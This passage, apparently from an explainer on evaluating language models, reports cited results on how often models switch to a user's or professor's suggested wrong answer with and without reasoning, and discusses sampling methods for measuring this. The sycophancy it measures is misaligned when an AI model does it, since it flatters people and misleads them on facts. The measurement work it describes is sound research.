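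Measuring the effect of reasoning requires a comparison with answers given without it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six older models. The table shows how often each model switched to a suggested wrong answer on factual questions that it otherwise got right.

| Model | User's suggestion, no reasoning | User's suggestion, reasoning | Professor's suggestion, no reasoning | Professor's suggestion, reasoning |
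|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results come from written answers under greedy decoding, but a probability read straight after the prompt, before the model reasons, would probably overstate sycophancy in the five models and understate it in Claude. The error can also vary between questions for the same model. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning removed the sycophantic answer on some questions and introduced one on others, so the probabilities could be correct on average but wrong on many questions.

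### What sampling several paths recovers

Sampling complete reasoning paths and recording the final answers estimates the average directly. In the Sydney example, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points with 20 paths and 2 with 500. Reading the answer's probability at the end of each path, instead of recording the answer, would reduce the variance by only 13%, because most of the variation is between paths. Answer probabilities therefore lose much of the precision that makes them attractive for short answers.

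Sampling from several points within a reasoning path can also show when the most likely answer changes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 16 open models and four sets of questions, mostly in maths and science. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 later became more likely. In some wrong responses, the right answer was the most likely at first but not at the end, while in others it was never the most likely. Models with similar accuracy differed in how often each pattern occurred. The same method could show whether a sycophantic model favours agreeing with the user from the start or comes to agree during its reasoning.

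Testers should let the model write these continuations itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting edited text into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. If a researcher writes the reasoning, the probability measured after it may depend on text the model would hardly ever produce.

A tester can measure the overall rate without seeing the reasoning. Each finished answer comes with newly sampled reasoning, so counting answers averages over the reasoning paths, even on a commercial service that hides them. As with any count, a small sample will usually miss rare paths.
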